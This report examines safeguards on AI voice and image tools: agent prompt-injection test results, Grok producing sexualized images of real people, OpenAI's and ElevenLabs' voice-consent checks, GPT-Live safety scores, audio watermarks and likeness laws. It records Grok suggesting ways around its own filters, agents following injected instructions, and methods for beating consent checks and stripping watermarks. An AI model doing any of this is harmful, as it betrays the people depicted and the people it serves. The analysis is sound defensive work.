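| Runs in which the agent followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

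Gray Swan, a security company, drew its test from 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. OpenAI collaborated on the test and published the results. The headline rate combines all three settings, so it does not measure how well Astra resists attacks through text in a screenshot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the setting mattered for GPT-5.6, with attacks succeeding more often through tools and outside content than through the chat.

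A resistance rate of 99.79% still lets about two attacks in 1,000 succeed. A single malicious page can reach thousands of agents, and the attacker can exploit any that fail. The attack success rate over 15 attempts better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and 8.5% is too high for an agent with unsupervised access to a bank account.

Asking the user for approval helps most when the model is weak. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Adding a policy on when to ask for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but cut Astra's only from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. It is harder to tell when to ask about a leak than about a purchase, because a leak can happen during a step that looks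 routine. People who approve 20 harmless steps in a row may also stop reading the requests.

### Grok and photos of real people

In December 2025 xAI let all Grok users generate and edit images on X, Musk's social network. Within weeks, people were using Grok to turn photos of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Users needed only a photo and a short written request, and Grok could post the result publicly.

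AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. According to Computer Weekly, the group found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these images showed people who presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the most widely quoted estimate. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* reports that CCDH researchers examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account published between December 29 and January 8. They found 101 realistic sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,300 across all the posts. The same method gave about three million sexualized images of people of all ages, roughly 65% of the posts.

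The sample contained 101 images that appeared to show children, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the total. The researchers also could not establish whether the people shown had consented, whether the original photos were already sexualized, or whether the images were illegal. They counted only public posts, so the estimate leaves out images made in Grok's separate app. The estimate is good enough to show that the problem was very large, but it is not a count of confirmed abuse images.

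xAI first limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Critics called this "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*. As with ElevenLabs, payment made users easier to trace but did not limit what they could make. In mid-January X announced a more direct safeguard, technical measures to stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It applied to free and paying users alike, but only where such edits are illegal.

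The new limits did not fully work. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people when users told it those people had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. Virginia state investigators later reported that Grok sometimes blocked a request and then carried out a nearly identical one worded differently, and that it suggested ways to avoid its own filters. Virginia also alleges that the January limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

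Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualized images on November 23, 2026, under state consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general argued that xAI had removed standard safeguards to attract users and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, answered that such material has no place on X or in Grok and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July it had sued one of them, a man it accused of making sexualized images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

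People who make such images are responsible for what they do, and suing them may deter some. But if roughly two-thirds of the images that Grok posted in those 11 days were sexualized, a few people with clever tricks cannot explain it. xAI could have added a better safeguard without solving a hard problem. It could have made Grok refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded picture, which doesn't require identifying the person or checking whether they agreed. This rule would block some people from making revealing pictures of themselves, but that is a small loss by comparison. Meta planned to let people generate AI images of anyone with a public Instagram account, but quickly shelved the plan after a backlash in the summer of 2026.

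Regulators acted early but have moved slowly since. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 and kept it open after X announced its new measures. The country's data protection regulator began its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. In October, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. By then X had agreed to block pornographic material consistently for users who had not verified their age.

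The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

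## 2025 to 2026: Custom voices are opened to customers

In December 2025, OpenAI widened access to custom voices, which customers create themselves, after holding the ability back for about three years. Salama (2025) announced the "broader access" in *Updates for developers building with voice* and suggested using the voices for support lines and brand avatars. He wrote that the newest models copied a speaker more faithfully than earlier ones. To keep the technology safe, OpenAI offered it only to "eligible customers", but Salama did not explain what made a customer eligible.

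Over the next year, OpenAI also let customers create a voice by describing it in words, and it replaced the model that speaks in ChatGPT.

### Copying a voice from a recording

OpenAI's developer guide sets out the procedure for copying a real person's voice:

1. The customer applies through OpenAI's sales team. If OpenAI accepts the organisation, it turns the feature on.
2. The speaker makes a consent recording. OpenAI supplies the phrase in 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and then gives OpenAI permission to build a synthetic model of it. The speaker must read the phrase word for word and add nothing, or the upload fails.
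3. The same speaker records a sample of at most 60 seconds. For use with GPT-Live, the sample needs at least five seconds of actual speech and 15 tokens of text, which is about one sentence.
4. OpenAI's software rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers.
5. The customer receives an ID for the new voice and can use it in its own products.

Each organisation can create up to 20 voices this way. OpenAI gives no reason for the cap, which allows enough voices for a brand but far too few for a service that copies every user's voice. The cap therefore has much the same effect as OpenAI's 2024 rule against partners building tools for individuals to create their own voices. It also limits the harm one dishonest customer can do, but a hospital that restores patients' voices would run out after 20 patients.

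### What the match proves

If the software works, a match shows that the same voice is in both clips and read the consent phrase. This blocks the easiest kind of abuse, uploading a clip taken from a stranger's social media account, because hardly anyone has posted a recording of that exact phrase.

The match does not identify the speaker. The phrase contains no name, and in its guide OpenAI does not ask for an identity document or describe a comparison with known voices. OpenAI's sales team can find out who the customer is, but the speaker is often someone else, such as a hired actor.

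One way a customer could get past the check is to clone the victim's voice with another company's product and use the clone to record both the phrase and the sample. The recordings would match because both use the same synthetic voice. OpenAI publishes the phrase in advance and accepts it as an uploaded file, so the attacker would have time to refine the fake. The guide does not mention a test for synthetic speech.

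A fraudster would gain little from this, however, because someone who already has a convincing clone can use it directly, without persuading OpenAI's sales team to accept an application. The trick would be more useful to a real business that wanted a famous voice in its phone system without paying for it. Such a business would look like an eligible customer, but it would have a name, an address and a contract with OpenAI, so it could be traced and sued.

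An attacker could also use a person who sounds like the victim. That person would read the consent phrase, and the attacker would submit a sample of the victim's voice and hope the software wrongly matched the two. OpenAI does not publish how often its software makes this error. A rate measured on random pairs of speakers would understate the risk, because an attacker would look for the most similar voice available. The sound-alike could also make both recordings in their own voice. The singer who imitated Bette Midler for Ford would have passed the check this way.

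The consent is also narrow, because the speaker agrees only to let OpenAI build a model. The consent phrase does not specify which company will use the voice, what the voice will say or how long it will be used. One recording of it can serve for several voices by the same speaker. An actor who does not want her voice used in gambling advertisements needs a separate contract with the customer. The guide mentions that someone may delete or revoke a voice, but it does not explain how speakers can request this.

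The consent recording is a reasonable version of the speaker check that OpenAI proposed in March 2024. OpenAI also proposed a "no-go voice list" of prominent figures, which the guide does not describe. OpenAI may keep such a list without disclosing it, but then a politician cannot find out whether the system would block a copy of her voice.

### Creating a voice from a description

On October 16, 2026, OpenAI opened its other method, prompt-to-voice, to all API customers, according to menow.fr's *OpenAI permet de créer une voix d’IA à partir d’une simple description*. The customer writes a short description, such as a calm adult voice with an American accent, a medium pitch and a steady pace, and the software generates a voice to fit. The description can also cover the speaker's apparent age, the voice's texture and how distinctive it should be.

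The two methods have quite different conditions:

| | From a recording | From a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Eligible customers, through the sales team | All API customers |
| Proof of consent | A set phrase and a sample from the same speaker | None |
| Voices per organisation | 20 | 100 |
| Where the voice works | GPT-Live and several older speech APIs | GPT-Live only |

OpenAI does not ask for consent in the second case because the customer does not supply anyone's voice. Instead, it tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Without the ban on fictional characters, customers could request an actor's voice by naming a film character, such as the AI companion voiced by Scarlett Johansson in *Her*.

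Customers may not create children's voices either. OpenAI's guide doesn't explain this rule, but people could use a synthetic child's voice for sexual conversations or to phone a parent and beg for money. The rule does little harm, since makers of children's stories can still use an adult narrator.

The guide presents these rules as instructions to customers. It does not say that the software rejects a description that names a celebrity, or that OpenAI compares the finished voice with real people's voices. OpenAI does warn that other customers may get similar voices.

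The Arizona State University analysis of Sky gives a rough idea of how close a voice generated from a description could come to a real person's. About 2% of some 600 actresses had voices at least as close to Sky as Johansson's was. If generated voices vary as much as those actresses' voices, about two of the 100 voices that an organisation may create would come equally close to any given actress by chance. A customer who described her pitch, accent and hoarseness would probably do better than chance. The customer could then use ordinary speaker verification software to score every voice against a recording of her and keep the closest.

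The resulting voice would resemble the actress's without copying it. It might make listeners think she had endorsed a product, but it probably wouldn't fool her family. Private people face even less risk, because a description of nine or ten vocal qualities fits thousands of speakers.

OpenAI has a better case for a resemblance check on described voices than on recordings. If a no-go list wrongly blocks a described voice, the customer can generate another one, whereas a person whose recording is wrongly blocked can't use their own voice. OpenAI could therefore set a strict threshold for described voices while inconveniencing few customers.

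### How ElevenLabs checks a voice

ElevenLabs has sold voice cloning to the public since 2023 and relies more on automatic checks. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes two checks on uploaded samples. One, No Go Voices, screens each sample and is meant to block clones of public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. ElevenLabs revises it as new elections approach. No Go Voices is essentially the list that OpenAI proposed in 2024.

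In the other check, Voice CAPTCHA, the user reads a new script aloud, and software compares the live recording with the uploaded sample. Because the script changes each time, an attacker cannot prepare a fake in advance, which is possible with OpenAI's fixed phrase. A match also shows that whoever is at the computer has the voice in the sample or can produce it, while OpenAI's check shows only that the speaker recorded the phrase at some point.

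The live reading has become easier to fake, though. In September 2026 ElevenLabs released v4, which needs ten seconds of audio to clone a voice, and v4 Turbo, a faster version for conversations. Infobae called ten seconds a drastic reduction from what the industry usually required. Microsoft's VALL-E, a research model, had needed only three seconds in early 2023. The increase in speed may matter more for security. According to Infobae, v4 Turbo can start speaking as soon as a language model begins to write. With a system that fast, an attacker could type in the new script and play the cloned reading into the microphone within seconds.

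One defence against this is to test whether the live recording is synthetic. Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a free classifier that recognises audio from its own systems. The company does not say whether it runs the classifier on Voice CAPTCHA recordings, and the classifier might not recognise a clone made with another company's system.

ElevenLabs does not publish error rates for either check or say how many people are on its list. In the earlier example with 1,000 protected voices, a false-match rate of 0.1% per comparison would block most ordinary customers. A company that sells voice clones can't accept that, so ElevenLabs presumably requires a close match before it blocks a voice, which would let some imperfect imitations of politicians through.

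ElevenLabs thus seems to give public figures more protection, since it describes a list of them, while OpenAI is stricter about who may become a customer. Both companies rely on comparing two recordings to protect private people. After this stage, ElevenLabs also automatically scans what customers generate for scams, hate speech and child sexual abuse, and it can trace a clip to an account. These checks help when a customer clones a voice with permission and then misuses it, which no consent check can prevent.

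### Checking a conversation that never pauses

Ordinary ChatGPT users still cannot create a voice. When OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, it gave them nine preset voices and described the model as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation". The company said safeguards stop the model from imitating a real person's voice, but did not say how they work or whether they include the classifier that checked GPT-4o's voice in 2024.

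OpenAI says it continuously checks what both sides say in a GPT-Live conversation, because the model decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, which leaves no natural pause for a check. The system can interrupt GPT-Live, end the conversation, steer the model to a safer answer or show sources of help on the screen.

This is an improvement on 2024, when the only response to a wrong voice that OpenAI described was ending the conversation. A milder response does less harm when the alarm is false. It also suits conversations about suicide, where hanging up could be the worst thing to do and OpenAI has the system offer crisis helplines. OpenAI also added further protections for teenagers and lets parents with linked accounts switch voice off. It may also notify those parents if there are signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent.

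OpenAI has not published how quickly the system reacts. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a check that takes two seconds lets about five words through. That is enough for an insult but not for instructions on making a drug, so live interruption works best against harm that takes longer to say.

At launch, the text model GPT-5.5 handled GPT-Live's harder questions, so those answers depended partly on GPT-5.5's safety training. OpenAI tested GPT-Live in this setup to match how people would use it in ChatGPT.

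In September OpenAI released GPT‑Live‑1 to developers, who can connect it to phone lines and choose a separate model to do much of the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), that model can come from a third party. The safety scores from July do not cover such a combination, because OpenAI did not test the third-party model.

Phone calls are also where fraud is most likely, and a caller who claims to be from the victim's bank can use a preset voice without a consent check. At the listed price of five cents a minute, 1,000 three-minute calls would cost $150, plus text model charges.

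OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards here. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes those for its earlier voice service, the Realtime API. Classifiers monitor sessions and can halt conversations that break OpenAI's content rules. Developers must also make clear to people that they are talking to AI, unless this is already obvious. Scammers will ignore that rule, so the classifiers matter more for fraud. Fraud is hard to detect, though, because a scam call can sound almost exactly like a genuine call from a bank.

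Some business customers can also choose Zero Data Retention for GPT-Live, in which case OpenAI stores no session recordings for download. OpenAI does not offer this option for creating a voice, so it should be easier to find out who made a suspicious voice than what the voice later said.

### The scores in the GPT-Live card

The system card contains two sets of scores. For the first, OpenAI took real conversations from users who had agreed to share their audio. The scores appear to give the share of responses that were safe, so higher is better. Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) is the predecessor, and both generations have a smaller "mini" model:

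| Real conversations | AVM | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

For the second set, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its own safety policies and turned them into speech:

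| Synthetic requests | AVM | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
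| Gore | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The clearest gain is in requests about illicit behaviour, where unsafe responses in real conversations fell from 26% to 3%, and from 40% to 6% for the mini models. Mental health remains a weak point, as GPT-Live-1 gave an unsafe response to about one in six synthetic requests on that subject.

OpenAI made both tests hard on purpose, so the scores are not the rates that an ordinary user would see. It also built the first test around cases that AVM had handled poorly, which makes the new model look better by comparison. If two equally safe models each failed on a random 10% of requests, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's selection was much less extreme, since AVM still scored up to 0.96, but it skews the scores in the same direction.

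This makes the result on emotional reliance more worrying than it looks. It was the only category in which GPT-Live-1 did worse than AVM, with unsafe responses rising from 12% to 18%, even though the test favoured the newer model. OpenAI called the change slight and not statistically significant. With two separate samples, a rise of this size becomes significant at the usual 95% level once each sample contains about 270 conversations. OpenAI did not publish the size of its test, but it was probably smaller than that. In the synthetic test, the score for the same category improved from 0.72 to 0.91. Real conversations seem the better guide, because they are often longer and more ambiguous, as OpenAI notes, and because people usually become attached to a companion over many conversations.

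It is also unclear how much of the first test involved sound. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it. If the model received only the transcript, the test left out background noise, accents and crying. In the second test, the model received computer-generated speech, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. The card reports that red teamers tried distorted audio but gives no result, although noise had seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

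### Fewer figures about voices

The GPT-Live card contains more figures than its 2024 predecessor on what a voice model says, and fewer on whose voice it uses or what it reveals about a speaker:

| Subject | GPT-4o card, 2024 | GPT-Live card, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output in an unapproved voice | Classifier with 0.96 precision and 1.0 recall in English | Red teaming, no figure |
| Identifying a speaker by voice | Refused 98% of the time when it should | Red teaming, no figure |
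| Questions about a speaker's traits | 84% handled correctly | Red teaming, no figure |
| Emotional reliance | Described from testers' remarks | Scores in both tests |
| Outside red teamers | More than 100, from 29 countries | Included, number not given |
| Political persuasion | Experiment with more than 3,800 people | No experiment reported |

OpenAI says early red teaming found voice cloning and impersonation to be "policy-compliant by default", so the company concentrated on problems that seemed more urgent, such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. If the finding is sound, that is a sensible use of testers' time. It would also be progress, because the testers worked without the outer layers of protection, and GPT-4o had occasionally imitated the user's voice unintentionally.

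OpenAI does not report how many times the testers tried to make GPT-Live imitate someone, in which languages, or with what methods. Without those details, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from the description "compliant by default". The 2024 figures had many faults, but readers could use them to calculate how often GPT-4o named a speaker when it should have refused.

The change in priorities may reflect how people use the product. OpenAI designed the new tests after observing real conversations in AVM, and more people probably talk to ChatGPT every night than try to make it imitate a neighbour. Still, OpenAI could have repeated the old tests with little effort, since it already had the questions and the classifier. Running the same test on both models would have shown whether a full-duplex design makes imitation more or less likely.

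The missing figures matter more with custom voices. A classifier that compares the output with the approved voice relies on that voice having been approved correctly. If a customer gets a clone of a stranger's voice past the consent check, the clone becomes the approved voice, and the classifier would allow output that matches it.

### GPT-Live-1.1 and the end of the older modes

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users GPT-Live-1.1, an updated model, and a smaller model called Quip. According to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026), the update improved the model's understanding of accents and added voices in several languages, including Bubbie, an English voice inspired by grandmothers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the update.

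kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reported that the new models generally matched their predecessors on safety but scored worse on sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance on AI, and violence. OpenAI said it would look into the causes and try to improve the scores in later releases.

Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, which relied on an analysis by i-SCOOP, described the four declines as significant and said they applied to the version in ChatGPT. The version for developers, released on November 19, improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories. Diario TI also described the two versions as the same model. If so, the difference must come from something outside the model, such as its instructions or the text model behind it, and a score for one product is weak evidence about the other.

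Scores on emotional reliance tests have now worsened in two successive comparisons, first from AVM to GPT-Live-1 and then from GPT-Live-1 to the ChatGPT version of GPT-Live-1.1. The first decline could have been chance, but the second makes that less likely. More natural speech may itself encourage attachment, in which case the problem will become harder to fix as OpenAI's voices improve. That is only a guess, because the tests measure what the model says, not how users feel. OpenAI said at the July launch that it was starting longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance, and the results, if published, could show whether more natural speech increases attachment.

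On November 10, OpenAI announced that it would retire its two earlier ChatGPT voice modes on December 11 and move their users to GPT-Live, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026). Almost all ChatGPT voice users had already switched. Advanced Voice Mode will continue to power live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can.

The other retired mode, Standard, was the last in ChatGPT to use a chain of separate models, a design that lets a developer check a complete written answer before anyone hears it. OpenAI deletes Standard recordings once it has transcribed them, unless the user has agreed to share them for training, but keeps GPT-Live recordings for 30 days.

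## 2024 to 2026: Marking synthetic speech, and the laws on voices and faces

Consent checks and live classifiers work only inside a developer's own product. Once someone saves and posts a clip, listeners need another way to find out where it came from, so developers have turned to watermarks and attached records. The person whose voice the clip copies also needs a way to get it taken down, and platforms such as YouTube have built search tools to help with this. Lawmakers have started to require some of these measures.

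### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a sound and that other software can find later. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish marks that give only a yes or no from marks that carry a short message, such as a number identifying the source. A simple yes-or-no mark takes three steps:

1. The developer picks a secret random sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each sample of the recording. Speech software often uses 16,000 samples a second.
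2. Software multiplies the sequence by a small number and adds it to the sound. If the samples have a typical size of 1,000, adding or subtracting 10 changes them by about 1%.
3. The detector multiplies each sample by the matching number in the secret sequence and averages the results.

In an unmarked clip, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the average is close to 0. In a marked clip, the pattern multiplied by itself adds 10 to each product, so the average is close to 10. The average varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of samples, or 2.5 for ten seconds of speech. With a threshold of 5, the detector would miss about 2% of marked clips and flag about 2% of unmarked ones. With 40 seconds of speech, each error rate falls to about three in 100,000.

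The secret sequence has to line up with the sound. If someone speeds the clip up by 1%, the two drift apart by about 160 samples every second, and the products cancel again. Newer systems therefore use two neural networks, one to add the mark and one to find it. Developers train them together and damage the marked sound before the second network checks it, for example with noise or compression, so that the networks learn a mark that survives.

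Google DeepMind's SynthID marks synthetic speech by first converting the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. It then adds the mark to the picture and turns the result back into sound. Google DeepMind says the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID, and says that nobody can copy the mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate. A forged mark would let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

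Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reported that Google's detectors for images and audio gave a verdict but no score, so the researchers could not measure how much each kind of damage weakened the mark. OpenAI's detector also returns only "detected" or "not detected" for audio. A tester could still play 500 marked clips over a phone line and count how many remain detectable, but OpenAI strictly limits the number of checks.

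### Attached records

The main standard for attached records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record gives a file's origin and edit history, and carries a digital signature from its issuer. It can hold far more information than a watermark but is easier to lose.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that the C2PA standard ties a file's provenance record to its exact bytes. Re-encoding a clip or uploading it to a platform can change those bytes and strip or invalidate the record. C2PA therefore allows software to find a lost record by reading a watermark in the content that points to it, or by computing a fingerprint from the content and looking that up in a registry.

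Fingerprints work on content that nobody marked, but a larger registry produces more wrong matches, as with stored voices, and each wrong match attaches someone else's record to the clip. Watermark detectors also raise false alarms. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a technology company, found that the built-in detector of TrustMark, an image watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version.

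OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024 and added SynthID to them in May 2026, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists only SynthID for audio. A journalist who checks an image may therefore learn which model made it and when, but a positive result for a voice clip may include neither detail.

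### Detection without a mark

If a clip has no mark or record, detection has to rely on the sound itself. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that most classifiers built for this use faint traces left by the vocoder, as Meta's classifier for Voicebox did.

Without a mark, a classifier's result is not conclusive either way. Someone can hide a fake by switching to a vocoder that the classifier has not learned to recognise, or discredit a genuine recording by passing it through a vocoder it does recognise, which adds the traces of AI to a real voice.

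### What a watermark survives

Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks whose code is public against 22 kinds of damage to the audio. They measured the share of the hidden message that the detector read correctly. Guessing gives about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means the message is lost.

| What happened to the clip | Share of the message read correctly |
|---|---|
| MP3 compression, noise or resampling | 0.7 or more for the four strongest watermarks |
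| Change of pitch | Below 0.6 for all nine |
| Re-recording from half a metre away | Near 0.5 for seven, high for two |
| Re-recording from 2.5 or 5 metres away | Below 0.6 for most |

The re-recording test used only five clips per watermark, so its results are rough. They are still worrying, because re-recording requires no skill. A scammer only has to play a clip on a laptop and record it with a phone.

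Phone lines cause a different problem because traditional calls use 8,000 samples a second, which cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) tested a new watermark on 72 clips of telephone speech. Its standard setting put part of the mark between 2,153 and 7,321 Hz, mostly above the limit, and in one test the detector confirmed only 72% of the clips. Moving that part to between 345 and 3,618 Hz let the detector confirm every clip under eight kinds of damage, but caused some loss of sound quality.

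This shows that a watermark can be made for telephone sound. However, the clips were already at telephone quality when the researchers marked them. A voice product usually marks its speech at full quality before sending it through the network, so its developer would have to choose the lower band in advance.

Watermarks may have more trouble surviving newer compression. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) wrote in *CRAW* that existing watermarks fail under noise-removal software and under neural codecs, which rebuild the sound from a compact code. Both are becoming routine in storing and sending audio. The rebuilt speech sounds much the same, but neural codecs aren't designed to preserve patterns that listeners can't hear. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) trained a watermark against two neural codecs and got promising results when testing it on others.

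Wen and colleagues could not include SynthID's audio watermark because it has no public code, and the other researchers were mainly testing their own methods. SynthID may do better than the watermarks that failed. Google claims that its watermark survives MP3 compression, but that is weak evidence that it would survive a phone call or a re-recording.

### Why a mark does not warn the person who answers

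To check a suspicious call with OpenAI's tools, the victim would have to record it, save the file and upload it, and by then may already have sent the money. OpenAI's service for developers accepts at most 60 seconds of audio at a time. The victim could also take "not detected" to mean that the voice is real, when the phone line may have damaged the mark.

A phone company could automatically check every call for a SynthID mark, so nobody would need to upload anything. But the mark shows only that an AI made the sound, and a dentist's automated reminder may carry it too. Criminals would also avoid products that add the mark, so most alerts could be for legitimate calls.

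People with time to investigate, such as a bank's fraud team, can ask for the original file and look for other evidence, as OpenAI recommends. A positive result can then show that an AI made a clip that someone claims is genuine.

Some researchers instead want to mark the speech of real callers. Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, describe an app that plays sound too high-pitched to hear and records its reflections from the caller's moving mouth. The app combines these movements with the speech to make a watermark, and the other person's phone checks that the two match. A cloned voice played from a computer has no mouth movements to match. The researchers tested the system with 22 speakers on eight models of phone, and it added less than 200 milliseconds of delay.

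Both people on a call need the app, which is realistic for a company's finance department but much less so for a family. Hao and colleagues assume victims use it for calls involving money or sensitive information, but a fraudster could call from an ordinary phone and claim the app is broken.

*CallShield* (2026), which also authenticates callers during the call, uses a 16-bit mark, and a single wrong bit can spoil the check. Under the weaker of two levels of simulated damage, the system read more than 91% of bits correctly in most cases. If errors are independent, 91% accuracy gives only a 22% chance of reading all 16 bits correctly (0.91^16). The system would have to repeat the message or correct errors, which takes time on a live call.

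### YouTube searches for copied faces and voices

A platform can also look for a person's likeness instead of the mark. This works whichever company's software made the clip, as long as the person has registered.

YouTube launched its likeness detection tool in October 2025 for some creators who earn money on the site. It later extended the tool to politicians, journalists and entertainers, and in May 2026 it began opening it to all creators aged 18 and over. According to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*, users submit a government ID and a selfie video. YouTube then scans uploads for AI versions of their faces and shows them any matches, which they can ask YouTube to remove.

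At that point the tool could not find a copied voice on its own. YouTube later said it would combine speaking voices with faces before the end of 2026 to make matches more accurate, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Enrolled creators can choose whether YouTube may train its detection models on their face and voice data. A real drawback of the approach is that people have to hand over the biometric data they want to protect.

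On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced a separate tool for singing voices. Artists opt in through participating music labels, and a representative can ask YouTube to remove matching AI songs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How recording artists are combating deepfakes on YouTube*. YouTube had promised such a tool in September 2024 and planned a pilot for early 2025. Infobae's *YouTube lanzó una herramienta para que los cantantes detecten imitaciones* (2026) reported that the company did not give an error rate, explain how it judges an imitation, or say how many artists are taking part.

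The music industry has a large problem with AI imitations of artists. Sony Music said that by the end of September it had requested the removal of more than 260,000 AI tracks imitating its artists, almost double its March figure. Vermillio, which sells protection against deepfakes, said that in 30 days it had removed 52,000 vocal deepfakes, which together had more than 2.2 billion streams and views. These are the companies' own counts, and both have an interest in showing that the problem is serious.

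The missing error rate matters because of YouTube's size. If YouTube compared a million new uploads with 10,000 registered voices, it would make ten billion comparisons, and a false-match rate of one in a million would produce 10,000 wrong alerts. Artists review the matches before requesting removal, which protects a tribute singer who sounds like a star. That protection is weaker if a label receives thousands of alerts and doesn't listen to the songs.

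The singing tool does not help a private person whose cloned voice appears in a speech or a prank. The face tool is open to more people, and a YouTube spokesperson said anyone could use it. But neither tool can find a clip that someone sends privately or plays over the phone.

### Who has to obey which law

The main rules differ in whom they bind:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound |
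|---|---|---|
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | In force since February 2024 | Callers |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | People who publish copied voices, and makers of tools meant mainly for unauthorized copying |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, through a Senate committee in June 2026 | People and companies that make or distribute copies, and platforms that knowingly host them |
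| Take It Down Act | Criminal ban since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | People who publish intimate images, and platforms |
| Illinois biometric law | In force since 2008 | Companies that collect face scans or voiceprints |
| EU marking duty | In force since August 2, 2026, and since December 2 for older systems | AI developers |
| EU limits on emotion recognition and biometric categorization | In force since February 2025 | Suppliers and professional users of AI |
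| EU ban on AI-made intimate imagery | In force since December 2, 2026 | Suppliers and professional users of AI |

**Robocalls.** Weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on calls covers AI voices. The law generally requires the caller to get the consent of the person called, so the company that made the voice model is usually not responsible. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, courts hearing private lawsuits no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the law, though they may still agree with it.

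Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their voice and covers simulations as well as recordings. It can also make toolmakers liable, but only if the main purpose or function of the tool is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A model built to imitate one singer would probably meet that test. A general service such as ElevenLabs has a good defence, because most of its uses don't require copying anyone without consent.

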